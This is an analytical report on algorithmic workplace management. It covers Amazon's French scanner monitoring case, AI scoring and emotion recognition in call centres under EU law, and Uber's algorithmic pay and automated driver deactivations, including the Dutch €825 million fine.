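A ten-minute gap in a worker's scans appeared as a blue bar on a supervisor's dashboard. Amazon publicly described the indicator as a way to spot "continued and abnormal failure" in its supply chain. During the CNIL's proceedings, it said the causes could include technical faults, workers who had not mastered a task, and excessive unauthorised breaks. The CNIL concentrated on the indicator's use to monitor workers, who might have to explain an interruption at any moment. It thought that supervisors already had enough real-time data to notice problems, and that weekly statistics were enough for appraisals and training.

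The court gave more weight to the threshold. It found the monitoring proportionate because the indicator registered only when a scanner was inactive for more than ten minutes in a row, which excluded shorter pauses, even frequent ones. PPC Land also reports that the indicator did not govern workers' legally required breaks.

The invented picker from the American example risked a warning because Amazon's American system adds all her gaps together. If each of her two trips to the toilet took nine minutes, the French indicator, with its ten-minute threshold, would have flagged only her 14-minute wait for the jammed conveyor. This supports the court's view that the indicator leaves room for ordinary pauses, although a worker with a long walk to the toilet could still exceed ten minutes.

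Weekly statistics would be little help in finding that jam, since a supervisor needs to know about it the same morning. They would work better for appraisals, where nobody needs an immediate answer. The CNIL's argument about necessity is therefore stronger when the data is used to judge workers than when it is used to run the warehouse.

### Short gaps around breaks

The CNIL and the court described the third indicator differently. In its announcement, the CNIL defined it as any scanner interruption of between one and ten minutes. Under that definition, it and the idle-time indicator together would let Amazon track almost every pause in a direct task. According to PPC Land, the court said the indicator covers only the time immediately before and after scheduled breaks, and found it too limited to be an excessive intrusion.

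The CNIL knew about this limit. Wolters Kluwer cites passages of the CNIL's decision in which Amazon says it records short gaps at "critical" times, meaning the start and end of shifts and breaks. Amazon's reason was that supervisors could not personally check whether thousands of people were at their stations. The disagreement was therefore more about how much the limit mattered than about undiscovered facts.

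If a worker stopped for six minutes in the middle of the morning, the short-gap indicator would flag the pause under the CNIL's description, but neither indicator would flag it under the court's, because the pause is under ten minutes and not next to a break. Under both descriptions, an indicator would flag a worker who returned from lunch four minutes late. If the court's description is right, the CNIL's most serious objection, that workers might have to justify every interruption, is much weaker.

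A supervisor could still see the time of each scan and find the six-minute pause by looking. The two indicators determine which pauses the software flags, but the underlying records contain the others too, so how long Amazon keeps those records matters a good deal.

### Thirty-one days of records

Amazon kept the scanner data and resulting statistics on every employee and temporary worker for 31 days. Supervisors could view them as raw data or as hourly, daily or weekly figures. The CNIL concluded that this breached the GDPR's rule of data minimisation. In its view, real-time data and a selection of weekly figures were enough for supervisors to help a struggling worker or move people between tasks, and weekly figures for each person were enough to plan work, assess employees and decide who needed training.

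Here the court agreed that Amazon had broken the rule. ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a bulletin from the association of Europe's highest administrative courts, summarises the breach as keeping the indicators for 31 days, without distinguishing between them, for various purposes. Under the GDPR, an employer must prove that it complies with data minimisation. Amazon listed uses such as reassigning workers, advising them and evaluating their performance, but did not show that these required a full month of every disputed indicator. The judges called this "serious negligence", according to PPC Land, and it was the main basis for the remaining fine.

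The court did not rule that 31 days was too long for every purpose. An employer might be able to justify keeping a record of storage errors for a month to plan training, but have no reason to keep a record of each idle period for more than a day. During the CNIL's proceedings, Amazon offered to cut the retention period to seven days, but it had not yet done so when the CNIL assessed the breach.

Storing detailed records for less time protects workers from being questioned later about individual pauses. From an average of 250 items an hour, a manager can see that somebody was slow last week, but not that she stopped for 11 minutes on Tuesday. Managers in the American warehouses sometimes ask about a gap weeks later, which they could not do if the company had deleted the details. But a worker may want those details to prove that a conveyor had jammed. Deletion would also do little to stop the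 awareness letters about falling performance, because Amazon needs only two weekly averages to find a drop of 10 percent.

### Limits on storage and limits on pace

The ruling restricts the data Amazon keeps more than what it measures, and it does not directly restrict the pace of work. Nobody in the case had to decide how many items an hour a person can reasonably handle. The CNIL accepted that Amazon's "high performance targets" could help justify the scanner system. Even if the CNIL had won on every point in court, Amazon would still have been free to raise its expected rate.

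French employers still cannot measure whatever they like. According to ACA-Europe, the court examined whether the indicators went beyond what Amazon's legitimate interests required, and whether they excessively infringed workers' privacy or their right to healthy and safe working conditions. Amazon's indicators passed partly because each was limited to one task, to gaps of over ten minutes, or to the time around breaks. An employer that flagged every one-minute pause throughout the day could not use the same arguments. The five-minute threshold that Amazon adopted in the United States in 2020 would be harder to defend than the French ten-minute one.

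The judges approved the Stow Machine Gun indicator partly because it did not make workers hurry, so an indicator that did might fail the same test. The judges did not have to decide how much pressure to work faster would be too much.

Commentators had expected the CNIL's decision to have wider effects. Wolters Kluwer praised the authority for acting like a labour inspectorate by entering warehouses instead of relying on individual employees to challenge their employer, and hoped other European regulators would follow. Freshfields, a law firm that advises employers, pointed out in *What Amazon's fine for "excessively intrusive" employee monitoring tells us about workforce GDPR rights* that the CNIL had found the monitoring disproportionate even though it accepted that Amazon's volumes and deadlines were exceptional. Companies with less demanding operations therefore had more reason to worry.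 The ruling removes much of that worry about real-time measurement but not about storage. It also leaves inspectors free to examine an employer's system as a whole, which individual workers can rarely do.

The CNIL's case may also have led Amazon to promise more than the law required. In response to the fine, it promised to withdraw the Stow Machine Gun indicator and raise the idle-time threshold from 10 minutes to 30. The court has since accepted the indicator and the 10-minute threshold, so Amazon no longer needs to make either change to comply with the GDPR in France.

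Regulators elsewhere in Europe could still take a stricter view. Amazon asked the Council of State to refer questions about the GDPR to the EU's Court of Justice, whose answers would have guided courts in every member state. The judges refused because they saw no reasonable doubt about the law. *Employee monitoring* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, lists the original fine as a national case. In France, the CNIL has continued to penalise employers. Its *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026) lists employee monitoring, along with cookies and data security, among the main subjects of the 83 sanctions it issued in 2025.

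## Call centres: scoring speech, scripts and emotion

For decades, call-centre employers could easily measure only how long agents' calls took. Speech recognition and language models now let them score what agents say on every call. Some vendors also claim their products can detect how agents feel, which is much harder to do and largely illegal in the EU.

### From handling time to a score for every call

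The automatic call distributors of the 1970s supplied the data for two measures that call centres still use. Average handling time is the time an agent spends talking, keeping callers on hold and writing up notes, divided by the number of calls. An agent who spends 400 minutes on 50 calls averages eight minutes. Schedule adherence is the share of scheduled time an agent spends on the scheduled task. If she is scheduled to take calls for 450 minutes and is available for 427, her adherence is about 95 percent. Neither measure shows whether she helped anyone, and she can lower her handling time by passing difficult callers to a colleague.

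Supervisors traditionally judged quality by listening to a sample of 1 to 3 percent of calls, according to CX Today's trade-press article *The Algorithm Never Blinks*, whereas AI systems can analyse every call. For an agent who takes 800 calls a month, the old sample would be 8 to 24 calls. One bad call out of eight could badly distort her average, so scoring all 800 is fairer in that respect, but it also means that every call she takes is judged.

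The software first turns the recording into text and separates the agent's words from the caller's. It then checks the text against a script or a list of legal statements, such as notice of the customer's right to cancel. Older programs search for set phrases, while a language model can recognise paraphrases and grade vaguer qualities, such as whether the agent understood the problem.

The next step is to estimate sentiment or emotion. Sentiment analysis usually works from the words, while voice-based emotion recognition uses pitch, loudness, speed and pauses. Some products do this during the call. Tools such as Cogito and CallMiner claim to measure tone of voice, speaking pace and adherence to the script, according to *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce* by Ameenah Salaam, secretary-treasurer of the Communications Workers of America (CWA), a union with many call-centre members.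 Salaam writes that the tools send the agent automatic coaching and alert managers through a live dashboard.

Finally, the software combines the results into a quality score. Some employers use the score only for coaching, while others put it directly into performance evaluations, according to Partnership on AI's *Major Themes and Findings*. Workers who received the feedback as coaching could adopt the suggestions that made sense to them. Evaluations often lacked context, which made their results more arbitrary, even though managers probably wanted to make them more rigorous.

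### How one wrong word reaches the score

Suppose a call-centre agent in Manila works for an employer that sets a pass mark of 80 for calls. She sells a phone contract to a customer in Britain and correctly tells him he has fourteen days to cancel, but the speech model is inaccurate with her accent and transcribes this as "forty days". A second model, which estimates empathy from the voice, classifies her level intonation as indifference.

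| Item | Maximum | Fair mark | Software's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the customer's identity | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Explaining the right to cancel | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Solving the customer's problem | 30 | 27 | 27 |
| Empathy | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 93 | 55 |

The wrong word alone would fail her by reducing her score to 63, while the empathy error alone would leave her with 85. A supervisor who listened to the recording would notice the transcription mistake at once, but one who read only the transcript would see an agent misinforming a customer and would probably confirm the fail. Human review works here only if the reviewer has the audio and enough time to listen to it.

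If the error happens once in 800 calls, it lowers her monthly average by less than a twentieth of a point. If it happens once in a sample of eight, it lowers the average by almost four points. Scoring every call therefore protects agents from random errors, but not from errors that recur because of how they speak. If the model misrecognises her speech on one call in five, her average falls by six points, however many calls are scored. Averaging also doesn't help if the employer treats a single missing legal statement as an automatic fail.

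Speech recognition has made more errors for some groups than for others. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average word error rate (wrong, missing and added words as a share of words spoken) was 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. Speech recognition has improved a great deal since then, so error rates are probably much lower now. An employer would still need to check its own software on its own staff, for example by having people correct a sample of transcripts from agents with different accents and then rescoring the calls.

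A language model that grades the transcript may catch some of these mistakes, since forty days would be an unusual cancellation period. But it can also give the same call different marks each time it grades it. Its explanation for a mark may sound convincing without reflecting how it produced the mark, so an agent who appeals needs both the explanation and a fresh assessment of the call.

### Can software read emotion from a voice?

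In *WavLM* (2022), Chen and colleagues tested a Microsoft speech model on a widely used set of recordings made by ten actors. The model labelled the speech as angry, happy, sad or neutral and was right about 71 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. A label counted as right if it matched the emotion that human listeners thought they heard. The model's labels therefore matched listeners' judgments of a performance fairly well, but detecting what a tired agent feels on a bad phone line is harder. Newer models may score higher, but a better score on acted speech would not show that they can do this.

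Emotion is particularly hard to judge from call-centre agents' voices because their job requires them to sound friendly whatever they feel. An employer might reasonably care only about how agents sound, but the score then measures a style of speaking, and styles differ between cultures. Salaam reports that workers of colour have told the CWA that systems which judge empathy are biased against them, and that other workers say the software does not recognise certain pronunciations. These complaints come from a union and do not show how large any bias is.

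Even a fairly accurate detector produces many false alarms when the emotion is rare. If agents are angry on 50 out of 1,000 calls, software that catches 70 percent of those calls but also flags 10 percent of the others will flag 35 angry calls and 95 calm ones. Almost three quarters of its alerts will be wrong. A supervisor who listens to the calls before acting can discard the false alarms, but a quality score that automatically includes every alert penalises agents for calls on which they were calm.

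The preamble to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, mentions "serious concerns" about the scientific basis of emotion recognition. It notes that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that even one person does not always express them the same way. The European Commission's guidelines on the Act support similar doubts by citing a scientific review of facial movements, which is weaker evidence about voices. The case against voice analysis at work rests mainly on the lack of good evidence that it works on real employees.

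### Budapest Bank

In February 2022, three years before the EU ban, Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints (about €650,000) for using such a system to analyse customer service calls. The EDPB's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains the authority's own summary of the case. Each night, software searched the day's recordings for keywords and estimated the customers' emotional state. It then ranked callers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and employees chose whom to ring back. The bank kept the results and the recordings together for 45 days.

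The bank also used the results to rate the quality of its agents' work and make them more efficient, according to *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI*, by the law firm CMS. *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, adds that the bank had no system of protections for the employees whose voices it analysed. The bank had not told customers about the analysis, and explained that doing so would make the introduction to each call too long.

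The bank relied on legitimate interest, the legal ground that Amazon used in France. The Hungarian authority found that the bank had not properly weighed its interests against people's rights, and had done nothing real to reduce the high risks that its own assessment identified. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the authority wanted a separate weighing for employees that took their subordinate position into account. DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case* reports that the authority also found the software poor at predicting customers' emotions, which makes it hard to argue that the software was necessary for that purpose.

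Employees decided whom to call, but the authority held that the bank was still making automated decisions because the software's ranking influenced them. Lewis Silkin doubts that Article 22 of the GDPR applies when a person makes the final choice. The objection is strong, but it does not undermine the fine, because the authority did not list Article 22 among the articles the bank had breached. The violations concerned the legal basis, transparency, the right to object and the design of the system.

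The authority ordered the bank to stop analysing customers' emotions and to continue the other processing only if it complied with the GDPR. CMS notes that the authority did not rule that using AI to analyse calls was unlawful in itself. A court later upheld the decision, according to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025).

### Where the EU ban draws the line

Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, includes the example of call centres that use webcams and voice recognition to track their employees' anger. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, which is data from technical processing of a person's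 body or behaviour, including the voice, face and typing rhythm.

| Use in a call centre | Position under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Inferring an agent's anger from voice or webcam | Banned |
| Doing so purely for the agent's own training | Allowed if HR does not see the results and they have no effect on the job |
| Monitoring agents' voices for signs of burnout | Banned, despite the health purpose |
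| Noting that an agent raised her voice | Outside the ban unless the software infers an emotion from it |
| Inferring a customer's anger from voice | Outside the ban |
| Inferring emotion from written text | Outside the ban |

The last row is the most relevant to language models. An employer may not use software that grades an agent's empathy by inferring her emotions from her tone of voice, but it could have a language model grade the transcript of the same call. The guidelines' example is an article rather than a transcript, so a court might disagree, but the same reasoning seems to apply to transcripts. If so, the ban would remove one source of bias but leave agents exposed to transcription errors and to an employer's rigid idea of what empathy sounds like.

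The Commission's guidelines allow call centres to track customers' emotions, for instance to help staff cope with angry callers. But an employer could also use this tracking to rank agents by how angry their callers were, without inferring the agents' own emotions, and the guidelines do not address this use. An agent who handles cancellations would presumably rank below one who books upgrades, whatever their skills.

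The software may also pick up both people on the line. The guidelines require safeguards for employees in such cases, but the Future of Privacy Forum thinks they treat the issue only superficially. The forum also finds it unclear whether the ban covers systems that infer emotions as a secondary function, such as a meeting transcriber that also reports the mood.

Uses outside the ban must still comply with the GDPR, and the Act classes emotion recognition outside work and education as high-risk. The detailed requirements for high-risk systems in biometrics and employment were delayed until 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that transparency duties, which cover permitted emotion recognition, have applied since 2 August 2026.

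### What call-centre workers report

The largest body of worker evidence here comes from surveys of CWA members. The union has worked on these with Cornell University and McMaster University, where Virginia Doellgast and Sean O'Brady, respectively, study call centres. Nearly 3,000 members answered the 2023 survey. Most said that automated feedback tools made their stress worse, and similar shares said the tools did not make work fairer, easier or more interesting, or improve customer service. Salaam also reports that greater use of AI tools was associated with faster work, more monitoring and discipline, more stress and lower job satisfaction.

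These results come from the union's own summary and cover only its members. They also cannot establish what caused the stress, because employers that already push their staff hard may buy more monitoring software. But tools that helped agents with training or with finding information about products and customers had a positive effect on job satisfaction, which makes it less likely that the respondents simply disliked new technology. An earlier report by Doellgast and O'Brady (2020) linked punitive uses of monitoring to more stress, which also suggests that the consequences of a score matter as much as the scoring.

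Employers often say they have the opposite aim. CX Today reports that in a 2025 survey by the research firm Omdia, the top reason North American contact-centre leaders gave for investing in AI was to reduce agents' mental load, stress and burnout. Both surveys could be accurate. A tool that drafts notes may save agents effort while another tool on the same screen adds pressure, and managers may be thinking of the note-drafting tool.

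AI can also make the job harder by changing which calls reach a person. Isaacs (2026), in *Angry callers, complex calls*, describes a customer who gives up on a chatbot and is extremely frustrated by the time an agent answers. Lee (2026), in *S. Korea*, reports a survey in which 63.1 percent of South Korean call-centre workers had received complaints related to their employer's AI systems. The average number of complaints per day rose by 18 percent after AI was introduced, from 8.55 to 10.08, though the comparison does not rule out other causes, such as a price rise. If the quality score includes the caller's mood, the chatbot's failures lower the agent's score.

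Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026) interviewed 34 telecommunications call-centre workers in Britain and Greece for *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace*. They argue that research on algorithmic management should focus less on technology to do justice to workers' experiences. The argument fits call centres well, because staff there faced tight schedules and constant measurement long before language models.

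Unions have won some limits. Salaam describes CWA contracts that require notice before monitoring sessions, reduce monitoring and reserve it for coaching instead of discipline. Others guarantee time between calls or restrict webcam surveillance of people who work from home. But home working gives employers other forms of control. *Spatial Control* (Doellgast, O'Brady and Kim, 2026) finds that control over where people work can make their jobs less secure, and that control over communication can weaken their collective voice. Local unions resisted with uneven success.

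### Outsourced data work and content moderation

Companies use similar methods on people who label data for AI systems and those who remove harmful posts from social media. The Aapti Institute, an Indian research organisation, and the German development agency GIZ studied this work through more than 35 expert interviews and three consultations. Their study focused on sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia, where contractors do much of this work for foreign technology firms.

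Software may send each worker a continuous queue of tasks and measure speed, volume and accuracy. Employers can also track mouse activity, keystrokes and idle time, and use webcams to confirm who is at the computer. Poor results can lead to a warning or removal from the job. Accuracy is harder to define in content moderation than in a warehouse, because a moderator must judge posts against a company's rulebook. If a rule is ambiguous, a moderator can make a sensible decision and still receive a lower accuracy score. Long exposure to disturbing material can also harm moderators' mental health.

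The institute found that people often still control parts of the process. At one firm, a worker under strain was able to discuss a lighter workload with a supervisor, which would be difficult if the only contact were a dashboard. Some contractors combine daily targets with ordinary online forms and group chats. The study relies largely on experts and discussions, so it is better evidence of which practices exist than of how common they are.

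### When AI helps the agent

The best evidence of benefits comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2025), in which the economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that sold business software. The agents answered customers in text chats, and an AI assistant based on a language model suggested replies and links to technical documents. Agents could edit or ignore the suggestions. The company introduced the assistant gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting for it.

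Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. An earlier version of the paper put the gain at 34 percent for new and less skilled workers. It also found that agents with two months' experience who had the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not. The most experienced and skilled agents got slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Customers were also more polite and asked for a manager less often.

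This was a large study of real work, although the company did not assign most agents to the assistant at random. It covered only text chats at one company, so it did not involve accents or transcription errors. Both this study and the CWA survey indicate that agents can benefit from a tool that offers them information and leaves the decision to them. The study did not test what happens when an employer uses the same technology to score and discipline people.

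The assistant's developers trained it on records of earlier chats, with emphasis on those of the best agents. The software could then pass on their methods to newcomers, which probably explains why newcomers gained most. But the top agents gained least, though they had supplied the most valuable examples. The researchers ask whether companies should pay workers for such data. This matters more where bonuses depend on rank, because an agent whose conversations trained the assistant could lose a bonus to colleagues who use it.

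## Uber: pay and dismissal by algorithm

Uber pays its drivers by the trip, and its software assigns each trip and sets its pay. Warehouse and call-centre workers are usually paid by the hour, and a score changes their income only if the employer acts on it. According to the Dutch data protection authority, Uber's software also closed some European drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 with no human involved, although Uber denies part of this.

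### From a fixed commission to a price for each trip

When Uber started in Britain, a fare depended on the trip's distance and duration. Uber kept a fixed share, at first 20 percent and later 25, and the driver got the rest. In February 2023 it announced dynamic pricing in London, and by that summer it had extended the system to the whole country. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) explains that Uber's software now calculates the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately. It takes into account the pick-up and drop-off points, the time, the chance that either side will cancel, and other factors that Uber does not disclose.

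One driver told the researchers that a passenger had paid £64 for a trip that earned the driver £32. Suppose the same driver then makes a short trip for £10 and Uber passes on the whole fare. Uber does sometimes pay a driver as much as the passenger pays, or more.

| | Passenger pays | Driver's pay at a fixed 25% commission | Driver's pay when set separately | Uber keeps | Uber's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
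| Long trip | £64 | £48 | £32 | £32 | 50% |
| Short trip | £10 | £7.50 | £10 | £0 | 0% |
| Both | £74 | £55.50 | £42 | £32 | 43% |

Uber still takes an average of 25 percent per trip, the same as its old commission, but it keeps 43 percent of the money overall. The stable average therefore does not prove that drivers are as well off as before.

Under the old system, if a fare rose by £4, the driver got £3 of it. Now Uber can raise a fare without raising the driver's pay. The driver is unlikely to find out, because the app does not show what the passenger paid and Uber bars drivers from asking. Around the end of 2024, Uber began to show drivers its average share for the week, but not its share of each trip. Drivers see their own pay before they accept a trip, so they can turn down a bad offer, but some suspect that refusing trips brings them fewer offers later.

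### What British drivers' records show

Binns and colleagues, computer scientists at Oxford, worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that campaigns for platform workers. With its help, 258 British drivers used their rights under data protection law to obtain their records from Uber. The records covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. They came from Uber's own systems, so they are better evidence than screenshots or drivers' memories. The researchers also held a session with 15 drivers to help decide what to measure.

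Drivers' hourly pay depends on which hours are counted. Uber counts the time from when a driver accepts a trip until the passenger gets out. A British employment tribunal also counted time spent logged in and waiting for work, and the Supreme Court upheld that view in 2021. The researchers calculated pay both ways, before deducting fuel, insurance and other costs.

| Average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
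|---|---|---|---|
| Including waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Most of the loss therefore came from longer waits, not from lower pay while working. Dividing the first row by the second suggests that drivers spent about 60 percent of their logged-in time on jobs before the change and 53 percent afterwards. If that share had stayed at 60 percent, hourly pay would have fallen by about 70 pence instead of more than £3.

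Drivers in the session complained that Uber had recruited thousands of newcomers. That would lengthen drivers' waits for work under any pricing system, which makes it harder to blame dynamic pricing. Uber has little reason to limit the number of drivers, because it doesn't pay them to wait and a larger pool means faster pick-ups for passengers. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the new pricing from changes in demand, traffic or the number of drivers.

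They also followed 114 drivers who had worked throughout the year before and the year after. Of these, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Average hourly earnings for the 114 fell from £18.52 to £17.07. Binns and colleagues call this a larger drop than in the whole sample, but it is 8 percent, compared with 14 percent for the whole sample. The two results would be consistent if the figures for the 114 drivers were not adjusted for inflation, but the researchers do not say whether they were. The drivers who earned more had worked similar hours and had similar experience to the others, but accepted slightly more of the trips they were offered.

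Uber's median share rose from 25 to 29 percent, while the mean stayed at 25. Its share was higher on expensive trips, as in the example above. The amount Uber had left after paying the driver rose by 38 percent, from £8.47 to £11.70 per hour on a trip. That comparison is less reliable than the one for pay because the earlier period, January 2020 to February 2022, includes the pandemic, and some of the increase may be inflation. Data on Uber's share is also missing for the year just before dynamic pricing, because the company changed how it recorded fares.

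Drivers had complained that they could no longer guess what a trip would pay. To check, the researchers trained statistical models on one year's trips and used them to predict pay in another. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a score below 0 means the model did worse than guessing the average for every trip. A model trained on trips from 2021 scored 0.84 for 2022, but one trained on trips from 2022 scored −54 for 2023, an extremely poor result. The researchers conclude that drivers' past experience had lost much of its value. However, a model trained on trips from 2019 scored 0.83 for 2024, so part of the 2023 failure may come from changes in Uber's records instead of its prices. Pay under the new system could also be predicted from recent trips, since a model trained on 2023 data scored 0.89 for 2024.

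The BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline* quotes Uber as saying that it did "not recognise the figures" and that some claims were "totally false". Uber also said that British drivers had earned more than £1 billion in the first three months of 2025, and that its average weekly share had been stable for several years. The earnings total does not contradict the study, because it can rise with the number of drivers while each driver earns less per hour. The study also found that Uber's average share was stable, but the two sides calculate that share differently. Uber leaves out passenger discounts and charges paid to third parties, such as London's congestion charge. The researchers include them, which could make Uber's share look larger than what it keeps.

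The sample is the study's main weakness. Uber has about 100,000 drivers in Britain, and these 258 had signed up with a campaigning organisation. Uber supplied their records between October 2023 and December 2024, after the new pricing had begun, so drivers whose pay had fallen may have been more likely to join. The study is good evidence that many drivers lost income, but a random sample might show a smaller average loss.

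### Does Uber pay each driver a personal rate?

Dubal (2023) argues in *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* that platforms have brought a practice from consumer pricing into wages. Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, defines algorithmic wage discrimination as paying people different hourly wages for broadly similar work, using ever-changing formulas that draw on detailed data about location, behaviour, supply and demand. The definition includes how jobs are assigned, since a driver with no trips earns nothing. The paper is based on more than eight years of fieldwork among Uber and Lyft drivers who were organising, mainly around San Francisco.

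Kala (2025), an economics paper, compares the practice to first-degree price discrimination, in which a seller charges each customer the most they will pay. An employer would instead offer each worker the least they will accept. Suppose two drivers are waiting outside a station. One has accepted almost every trip above £8, while the other usually refuses anything below £11. A company that offered everyone the same rate might have to pay £11 to be sure of a driver. A company that knew both histories could offer the trip to the first driver for £8 and keep the other £3. People who urgently need money tend to accept low offers, so they would lose the most.

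Dubal describes three ways Uber uses pay to influence drivers. The first is the basic fare, which in California depended on time and distance until Uber replaced that formula with "Upfront Fares" in 2022. The second is the surge, which raises fares in busy areas. Drivers reported seeing different surge rates in the same place. The third is the "Quest," a bonus for completing a set number of trips. Uber does not offer Quests to every driver, and the terms vary.

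A driver named Domingo had completed 95 of the 96 trips he needed for a $100 bonus, then waited 45 minutes in a popular area for the last one. He suspected that the software was favouring drivers further from their bonuses. Dubal recorded similar complaints 28 times between 2020 and 2022. Long waits also happen by chance, and people remember the ones that made them miss a bonus. Drivers cannot check which explanation is right, but Uber could use its own records to compare the wait before the last trip a driver needs for a bonus with that driver's other waits at similar times and places.

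Good evidence supports one of Dubal's claims, that drivers earn different amounts for similar work and cannot find out why. The British study found the same. Such differences can arise even if the software treats everyone alike. Dubal discusses research by Cook and colleagues on more than a million American drivers, which found that women earned less per hour than men. They attributed the gap to where people drove, their experience and their speed. Dubal argues that the company is still responsible because it chose a pay system that rewards those things.

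A more serious possibility is that Uber estimates the lowest pay each driver will accept. Dubal presents this as something the technology allows, not as a proven fact. In 2024, Uber's chief executive told investors that the company was focusing on offering "the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' preferences and behaviour. This could mean setting different pay rates for individual drivers, or just sending long trips to those who like them.

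Drivers have tried to test whether Uber offers them different pay for the same trip. WFDD (2023), an American public radio station, reported on two brothers who opened their Uber apps in the same room. They saw nearly identical trips, but Uber offered one of them slightly more. The difference might have come from their histories, a temporary promotion or a random experiment by the company, but the brothers could not tell. To rule out chance, they would need to repeat the test many times with several pairs of drivers and compare offers for exactly the same trip at the same moment.

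The British records are a better clue. The model that scored 0.89 for 2024 explained almost nine tenths of the variation in pay, using details such as distance, duration and time of day. If pay depended mostly on a driver's personal history, these details would probably predict it less well. Smaller personal differences are still possible, and a model of completed trips cannot show whether Uber sends some drivers better offers. It would be useful to add each driver's past acceptance rate to the model and see whether the predictions improve.

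Dubal wants a ban on algorithmic wage discrimination, with no option for workers to waive it. In an article for Equitable Growth, an American research organisation, Dubal argues that making drivers employees would not be enough. They would gain a minimum wage and overtime pay, but the company could still personalise pay above that minimum. The article leaves open whether a ban should cover all digital bonuses or allow those that an employer offers to everyone on the same terms. A ban on all digital bonuses could stop Uber from offering extra pay to bring drivers to a stadium after a concert, which helps both passengers and drivers. A rule that drivers in the same place must get the same offer for the same trip would prevent personalised rates without ending such bonuses.

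Dutch courts may have to decide whether Uber can legally use an algorithm to set pay for each trip. In a collective claim described by Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website, WIE International argues that Uber's automated pay and trip allocation breach Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions. Uber could hardly have a person review every trip, so if the claim succeeded, it would probably have to return to a simpler formula or show that a legal exception applies.

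### The €825 million fine

On 17 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for using software to close drivers' accounts and for not telling drivers enough about it. It is the second-largest GDPR fine so far, after Meta's €1.2 billion in 2023, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

The case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, took drivers' complaints to the CNIL, the French authority that fined Amazon. The case involved 171 drivers and incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. It had already fined Uber €10 million for failing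 to inform drivers and €290 million for transferring data outside the EU, according to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026).

Uber's systems flagged drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking a detour to increase the fare or accepting trips without meaning to complete them. Low ratings from passengers could also lead to an account being closed. The authority and Uber agree about some of these closures but not others.

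| Reason for closure | Temporary | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected fraud | The authority found these fully automated; Uber says they were usually brief | The authority's finding does not cover these; Uber says a person always reviewed them |
| Low ratings | The authority found these fully automated | The authority says software sometimes made the decision; Uber says it never did |

Uber also considers the fine disproportionate. It says it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one of the years in the case and leaves out drivers whom Uber suspended for suspected fraud, so dividing the fine by 126, which gives about €6.5 million per driver, overstates the fine per affected driver. The authority also based the fine on Uber's 2025 turnover, so the amount reflects the company's size as well as the harm to drivers.

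It is harder to tell whether the temporary closures affected drivers seriously enough for Article 22 to apply. A suspension of a few hours may be a nuisance for someone who drives on Saturdays, while a full-time driver who loses a week's work may be unable to pay the rent. A court that considered brief suspensions too minor could overturn much of the decision even if it accepted the authority's account of the facts.

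Uber has a reasonable case for suspending some accounts automatically. If a passenger reports that a driver is drunk, the company should suspend the driver at once and investigate afterwards. A suspicious detour is less urgent, since Uber could hold back the disputed part of the fare while a person looks into it. Automatic suspension is hardest to justify for low ratings, because an average that has declined over months is not urgent.

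According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, Uber has stopped the violations. Uber has appealed against the fine, and there is no final ruling. Large fines often shrink on appeal, as Amazon's did in France. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers request their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for drivers.

### When human review is only symbolic

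Uber defends itself partly by claiming that people reviewed its permanent account closures. In an earlier case, Dutch judges had disagreed about whether such a review was real. Uber had closed the accounts of four drivers, three in Britain and one in Portugal, for suspected fraud. Its software flagged possible fraud, and two risk-team employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first ruling, reports that the judge accepted this as human intervention.

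The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding in April 2023. It held that the decisions were solely automated because the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act" (Turner, 2023). *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes software that applied dozens of rules before the employees saw a case. The drivers had no chance to give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples of the risk team talking to a driver after a first warning before deciding whether to close the account permanently.

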